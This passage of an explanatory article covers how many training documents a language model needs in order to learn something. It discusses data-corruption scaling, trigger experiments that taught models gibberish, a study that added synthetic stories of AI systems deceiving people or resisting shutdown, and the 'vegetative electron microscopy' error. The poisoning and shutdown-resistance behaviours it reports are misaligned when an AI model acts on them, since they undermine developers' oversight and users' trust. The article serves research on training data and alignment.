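with A and B constant. The first term is the information lost and the second is the damage from corruption. The best cap makes the two terms similar in size, which gives τ proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)) and an error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If clean examples are plentiful, the error is instead roughly

(A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × ε × τ)²

with different constants, and the best cap gives an error proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 with scarce clean examples and 1 with plentiful ones.

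The difference arises because one corrupted example can overwhelm the clean ones when a feature has only a few of them. The share of corrupted examples then determines only how many features this happens to. When clean examples are plentiful, they dilute the corrupted ones on every feature. By analogy, a few documents should matter most on a subject that almost nobody else has written about.

This is only an analogy, because Halder and colleagues measured general damage, not whether a model learned a particular claim or behaviour. They also corrupted larger shares of the data than the trigger experiments did, and they present the link between their simple model and real language models as a hypothesis.

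### Changing an attitude with 1% of the text

Researchers have used far more text to change how a model behaves across many situations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, they added machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1% of the text. The AI systems behaved as their developers intended in one set of documents, and did things such as deceive people or resist being shut down in the other.

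The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team included another 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents to test whether any change extended to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any instruction tuning.

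| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, which carried over fully to the scenarios without matching documents, while the misaligned examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had become more random in its choices rather than more inclined to misbehave.

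The web already contains a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly, which may be why adding more changed so little. The filter that removed text about AI took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, including some harmless material. Detailed examples of an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it are probably much rarer. If this explains the different effects, the documents with the larger effect were the ones that fitted the existing text less well.

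Each of Tice and colleagues' sets held about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, or roughly 7.5 million in total. That is about 30,000 times as many as the 250 that trained models to write gibberish. Tice and colleagues tried only one model size and did not look for the smallest number that would work, so they leave open whether a fixed number would be enough for larger models.

Adding aligned examples late in training reduced the amount needed. In another version, the team added them only in the last billion tokens, where they made up half the text. This used about a tenth as much added text, or about 680,000 documents. After instruction tuning and preference training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given aligned examples throughout training.

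The benefit of the aligned examples lasted through that later training. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given aligned examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on misaligned examples ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

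### A phrase from misread columns

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell how many documents it learned something from. One of the better-documented cases is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) trace its appearance in AI output to errors in training data and call it a "digital fossil".

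The phrase seems to have very few original sources. ZME Science traces it to two papers from the 1950s. According to Gizmodo, software apparently read straight across two columns of text in one of them, a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, and joined words from unrelated sentences. Mind Matters' *A brand new type of glitch* also describes a translation error that put the phrase into some Iranian papers.

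Retraction Watch reported in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* that a search for the phrase had found nearly two dozen articles by early 2025. That number is a poor guide to what any one model learned from. At least one of the articles dates from 2024, so GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could not have learned from it. But the web may hold many copies of the same article or scan, and each copy could count as an exposure. Some of the articles may also contain the phrase because a language model was used to write them, and later models could then learn it from those articles.

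GPT-3 more likely picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from training than from web search, because it produced text without searching the web. Witzenberger told Freethink, for *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that the phrase appears with GPT-3 but not with older models. His team thinks the likely source is Common Crawl, a free collection of text from billions of web pages that many developers use. That would also explain why the phrase turned up in output from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The comparison with older models is only suggestive, because GPT-3 was much larger as well as trained on different text.

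Anyone repeating the test now would have to turn off web search, because a model could otherwise find the many articles about the phrase. Even without search, a newer model may have been trained on those articles and learned that the phrase is nonsense.

The case shows that a model can pick up a phrase that probably appeared in few original documents, but a phrase is easy to learn. "Electron microscopy" is a common term, so once a model has written "vegetative electron", it is very likely to write "microscopy" next. Only the step from "vegetative" to "electron" is unusual. Producing the phrase is also no evidence that a model would describe vegetative electron microscopy as a real technique or explain how it works.

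### Ten documents on a new idea

Suppose an economist invents a kind of auction, calls it the Quorvan auction, and publishes ten documents about it online. Whether a future language model learns the idea depends first on how many of those documents get into its training data.

A developer may miss some of the documents, and may train on only part of what it collects. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on about 5% of an open dataset. A random 5% sample has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of including at least one of the ten documents.

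Developers then commonly filter what is left with automatic rules that remove low-quality or toxic text, since nobody could read it all. A filter can also remove a good document because of its subject. In the part of their article republished by Information for Practice, a New York University site, Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete their own explanation of the error.

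Deduplication removes repeated text, so ten copies of one article are a poor substitute for ten different ones. The table shows a made-up case in which a developer collects 60% of documents and its filters keep half of those.

| Stage | Ten different documents | Ten copies of one document |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 | 10 |
| Collected | 6 | 6 |
| Left after filtering | 3 | 6 or none |
| Left after deduplication | 3 | 1 or none |

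A filter that uses only the text will either keep or remove all ten copies, so the economist could lose them all. If the ten documents differ, about three survive on average.

The model will probably not be able to explain the Quorvan auction from memory after seeing only three documents about it. A hundred documents failed to teach models even to write gibberish after a trigger, and an auction has rules that a model would have to remember. The gains from three widely spaced exposures would also mostly fade by the end of a long training run. This prediction is somewhat uncertain because BLOOM, a much larger model than those in the trigger experiments, answered some questions that had only around ten matching documents.

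One advantage of the name is that no other text about the Quorvan auction conflicts with whatever the model does retain. If the economist had called it the "fair auction", the model would already associate those words with many other meanings. If the ten documents instead claimed that a well-known type of auction works differently from what textbooks say, thousands of other documents would contradict them.

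If a model learns the idea, the wording of the documents affects what it can do with it. Because of the reversal curse, the documents should sometimes give the name before the description and sometimes after it. Some should present the idea as questions and answers. If the economist wants models to connect the Quorvan auction with another new idea, at least one document should discuss both.

All of this probably matters less than whether other people write about the auction. If 50 economists each publish five documents on it, there will be 250 documents before any are lost, and their wording will naturally differ. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" spread similarly, from a couple of scanned papers to nearly two dozen articles, without anyone meaning to promote it.

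An assistant with web search could describe the auction correctly on the day the first document appears, without any training on it. This works as long as the search engine finds the page, even if the page is never collected for training or is removed by filtering or deduplication. The economist could easily mistake a correct answer for evidence that the model has learned the idea.

To check whether a model has learned anything from the ten documents, the economist should turn off web search and ask for details that can't be guessed, such as the size of the deposit bidders must pay. A model may correctly say that bidders submit offers and one of them wins just from knowing how auctions usually work. The economist should also put the same questions to an older model whose training ended before the documents appeared. If the older model does just as well, the newer one has probably learned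 nothing from the documents.
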